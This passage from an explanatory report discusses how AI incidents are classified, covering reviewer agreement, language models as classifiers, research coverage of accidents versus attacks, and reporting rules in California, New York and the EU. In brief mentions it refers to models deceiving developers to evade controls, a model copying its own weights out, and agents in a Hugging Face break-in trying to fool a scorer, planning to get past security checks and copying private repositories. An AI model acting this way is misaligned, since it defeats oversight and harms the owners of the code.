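κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low here because both reviewers saw an attack in only four of the 16 incidents where at least one did.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has measured agreement on real incidents, but only in a small pilot for its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents from reports, using the same instructions. Two of the scales are ordered, so the researchers used a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings. A disagreement between 1 and 4 therefore counts nine times as much as one between 2 and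 3.

| What the reviewers judged | Weighted kappa | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of ten types of harm | 0.31 | Fair |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 0.56 | Moderate |

Ten incidents are too few for precise figures, but the results suggest that trained people can read the same reports and judge the severity of the harm rather differently.

For entity, intent and timing, the pilot measured agreement only by the percentage of identical answers. This is an especially weak test for timing, because two reviewers who each placed 98 per cent of incidents after deployment would agree about 96 per cent of the time by chance.

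The pilot also compared eight language models with the labels that the two reviewers settled on after discussion. On entity, intent and timing, all eight matched these labels more often than the reviewers had matched each other. But the reviewers may also have matched the final labels more often than they matched each other. If they agreed on 70 per cent of cases and each reviewer's label was chosen in half of the rest, each would match the final labels 85 per cent of the time. A model that scored 75 per cent would then beat the "human baseline" of 70 per cent but do worse than either reviewer.

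The models did much worse on the EU risk levels. Four of the eight had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the final labels less than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on every scheme. But the researchers had developed the new wording on the same ten incidents, so it may work less well on others. They plan to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

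The evidence for the other schemes is thinner:

- **The MIT repository.** One person coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. Two of them did agree on 21 of 23 articles in a trial, but that was about which articles to include.
- **CSET's taxonomy.** Two annotators classified each incident independently, and the AI Incident Database explains that a peer review followed before publication. This should have caught some mistakes, but the reviewed labels cannot show how often the annotators had first disagreed.
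- **Goals, Methods and Failures.** Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement as a sign that an incident is hard to diagnose. This is reasonable, although a badly defined category would produce disagreement too.

There seems to be no comparable figure for failures of AI agents or for security incidents involving AI. Cisco expects that five researchers would classify its hardest cases differently, but this is an informed guess. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on a taxonomy that aviation investigators use to sort causes into four levels, including the organisation's processes and unsafe supervision. That taxonomy would cover OpenAI staff's decision to let agents keep using a message board. But aviation investigators work from formal reports of accidents and near misses, while people who classify AI incidents often have only news articles.

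*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) derives its categories of causes and responsible parties from 202 incidents. The categories should fit those incidents well, so a better test is whether people who did not develop them can apply them to new incidents.

### Which failures do researchers study?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics by the risks they address, which gives another view of coverage. The table totals its counts for the safety categories that are most clearly accidental or adversarial.

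| Group of risks | Labels | Most common category |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified or evaluated systems | 795 | Poor modelling choices (282) |
| Changing conditions | 470 | Inputs unlike the training data (140) |
| Unsafe exploration and mistaken goals | 394 | Wrongly specified goals and rewards (145) |
| Noise and outliers | 339 | Brittle internal representations (127) |
| Adversarial attacks | 314 | Small changes to inputs (130) |

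The four accidental groups received 1,998 labels in total, more than six times as many as adversarial attacks. Among the attacks, small changes to inputs received more labels than jailbreaking (82) and data poisoning (33) combined, although attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. Reward hacking received 97 labels, and collusion between AI systems received six.

The ratio depends partly on how the categories are defined. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put backdoors, with 22 labels, under a lack of monitoring, although someone has to plant them. They put malicious deepfakes under adversarial attacks, although making one is usually misuse. An input unlike the training data may arise by accident or come from an attacker. Moving these categories would change the ratio, but accidents would probably still be the larger group by a wide margin.

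The labels also reflect the judgement of only one of the two researchers, who read just each paper's title and abstract. Nobody independently checked the labels. A paper can have up to three labels, so it can appear in several rows. The collection ends in July 2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the figures do not show how researchers responded to it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did measure agreement on a different question, how far each paper engages with the other field and combines ideas from both. Agreement between their scores and a language model's gave kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own when convinced, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures therefore reflect the influence of the model's reasons on their scores as well as agreement between the two.

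### Laws that have to give an answer

Reporting laws are taxonomies with only two categories, reportable and not reportable. A researcher can file a difficult case under "Other", but a company with a legal duty to report has to decide whether the incident meets the definition.

California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Two others are tampering with or stealing a model's weights (its parameters) and losing control of a model, but each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a developer's test designed to elicit it does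 not count.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, so classifying one doesn't require deciding whether it was an accident or an attack. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

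New York's legislature took a third approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered several warning signs, including stolen model weights and a model acting without a user's request, but only if they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act brought it much closer to California's law.

| Event | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | EU AI Act |
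|---|---|---|---|
| An accident | Only if it is catastrophic, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone | If it causes critical harm, or if a critical failure of controls shows a higher risk of it | If it leads to one of the listed harms |
| Theft of model weights | Only if it leads to death or injury | If it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Not by itself |
| An AI system acting outside its authorisation | If it causes death, injury or catastrophe, or involves the kind of deception described above | If it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Only if it leads to one of the listed harms |

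California's condition on theft leaves a serious gap in early warning. Stealing a model's weights injures nobody right away, and by the time someone is hurt, it will be too late to get the weights back. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills the same gap in the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. These breaches include theft by a person and a model copying its own weights to the outside.

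Applying these definitions to the break-in at Hugging Face still takes a lot of judgement. Nobody was killed or injured, so under California's law the main question would be whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. A lawyer would have to decide whether trying to fool an imagined scorer, or planning to get past automated security checks, counts as deceiving the developer, and then whether it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the EU definition, the lawyer could ignore the agents' motives but would have to decide whether copying four private code repositories is serious harm to property.
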